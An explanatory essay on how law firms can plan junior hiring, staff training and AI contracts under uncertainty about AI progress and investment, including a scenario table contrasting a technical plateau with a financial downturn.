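Law firms have to decide how many juniors to hire years before they know what AI will be able to do. Suppose a firm wants 20 new senior lawyers in eight years and one junior in five stays that long, so it has to hire 100 juniors. If it expects AI to halve its need for new senior lawyers, it may hire 50. If progress then stalls, it will have 10 new senior lawyers instead of 20, and it may struggle to recruit the rest if its competitors also hired fewer juniors.

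Hiring too many juniors is easier to correct than hiring too few. If a firm hires 100 juniors and AI then does much of their work, the firm will pay unnecessary salaries for a while, but it can hire fewer people in later years as others leave. Because the pace of AI progress is uncertain, firms have reason not to cut junior hiring sharply based on a forecast.

Existing models may reduce demand for junior lawyers even without further progress. Son said that clients had become much less willing to pay for juniors' time, and those fees had long funded their training. He expected firms to change how they paid and trained juniors. But in the National Law Review's survey, 58% rejected the idea that AI would replace entry-level lawyers within five years, and 20% thought it likely.

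Firms may also find it harder to develop lawyers' judgement if juniors do less routine work. LawSites reports a concern that a generation of professionals may take longer to become independent, whereas Bloomberg Law found in a survey that AI was not eroding skills. Both can be true, because experienced lawyers can keep their skills while new lawyers learn them more slowly. Surveys taken in 2026 can't settle this because most of the lawyers affected have only just started work.

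McGreal's argument about time is strongest for training. If staff need six months to learn a new way of working, they are learning for half the time when the firm changes it every year, and for a sixth of the time when it changes every three years. Legal Tech Monitor's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that most law firms still had no formal AI policy or training programme, although nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI at work. A slowdown would help these firms catch up, but they can start training staff now because some skills, such as checking a citation against its source, are useful with any model.

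### A technical slowdown and a financial one

A fall in AI investment would affect law firms quite differently from a plateau in the models, and it could happen while the models were still improving. In *State of the US Legal Market 2026 analysis*, Arvizu, an analyst at Thomson Reuters, considers what would happen to law firms if the AI bubble burst. Clients would have less money and examine their legal bills more closely. Demand for expensive legal work could fall sharply, and firms that had spent heavily on AI without a plan for earning it back would face higher costs and pressure to cut their rates.

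Law firms had become more exposed to such a shock. Their technology spending rose by 39.3% between 2021 and 2025. Fees per lawyer rose by 16.8%, but profit per lawyer by only 8.4%, and most of the growth came from higher rates. Arvizu thinks a client might accept an associate's rate of $2,000 an hour in good times but move to a cheaper firm in a downturn.

Losing fees would probably matter more than the money spent on AI. A hypothetical firm with $100 million in fees and $65 million in costs, including $2 million for AI subscriptions, would make a profit of $35 million. If clients cut their spending by 10% and costs stayed the same, profit would fall to $25 million. Cancelling every AI subscription would recover only a fifth of that loss, and might slow the remaining work. Arvizu advises firms to use AI in ways that clients can see are worth paying for. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI, so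 it has an interest in that conclusion, but the risk he describes would also affect firms that don't buy AI.

A stock-market shock can also come from progress that investors consider too fast. Shares in legal publishers fell in February because investors thought AI might replace their products, the opposite of the worry behind a burst bubble. The direction of investment and the pace of progress therefore have to be considered separately:

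| Progress and investment | Legal AI vendors | Law firms and clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, rising investment | Money is easy to raise, but general models soon match new features | Short contracts make sense, and staff have to keep retraining |
| Fast progress, falling investment | Models keep improving, but vendors without cash fail or merge | Tools improve while clients cut their legal budgets |
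| Slow progress, rising investment | Features last longer, and vendors compete more on data, service and price | Long contracts are safer, and firms have time to reorganise |
| Slow progress, falling investment | Valuations fall, and models may become more expensive | Firms have time to experiment but less money to do it |

Legal AI in 2026 was in the first row, while Blyd had forecast the third. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School came closest to the second. He predicted in the National Law Review that agents would start to deliver large productivity gains and that there would be an AI-led fall in the stock market the same year. Jeremy Bock of Tulane University leaned towards the fourth, expecting more people to see language models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them. He also thought AI deals might decline from their 2025 peak.

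The situation in the second row is a plausible next step if investment falls. Models could keep improving as data centres already under construction opened, even while vendors ran short of money. A law firm could then have excellent models to choose from but a supplier that was about to close. To prepare, it would need a contract that let it leave, and its instructions, templates and review records in a form it could move to another product.
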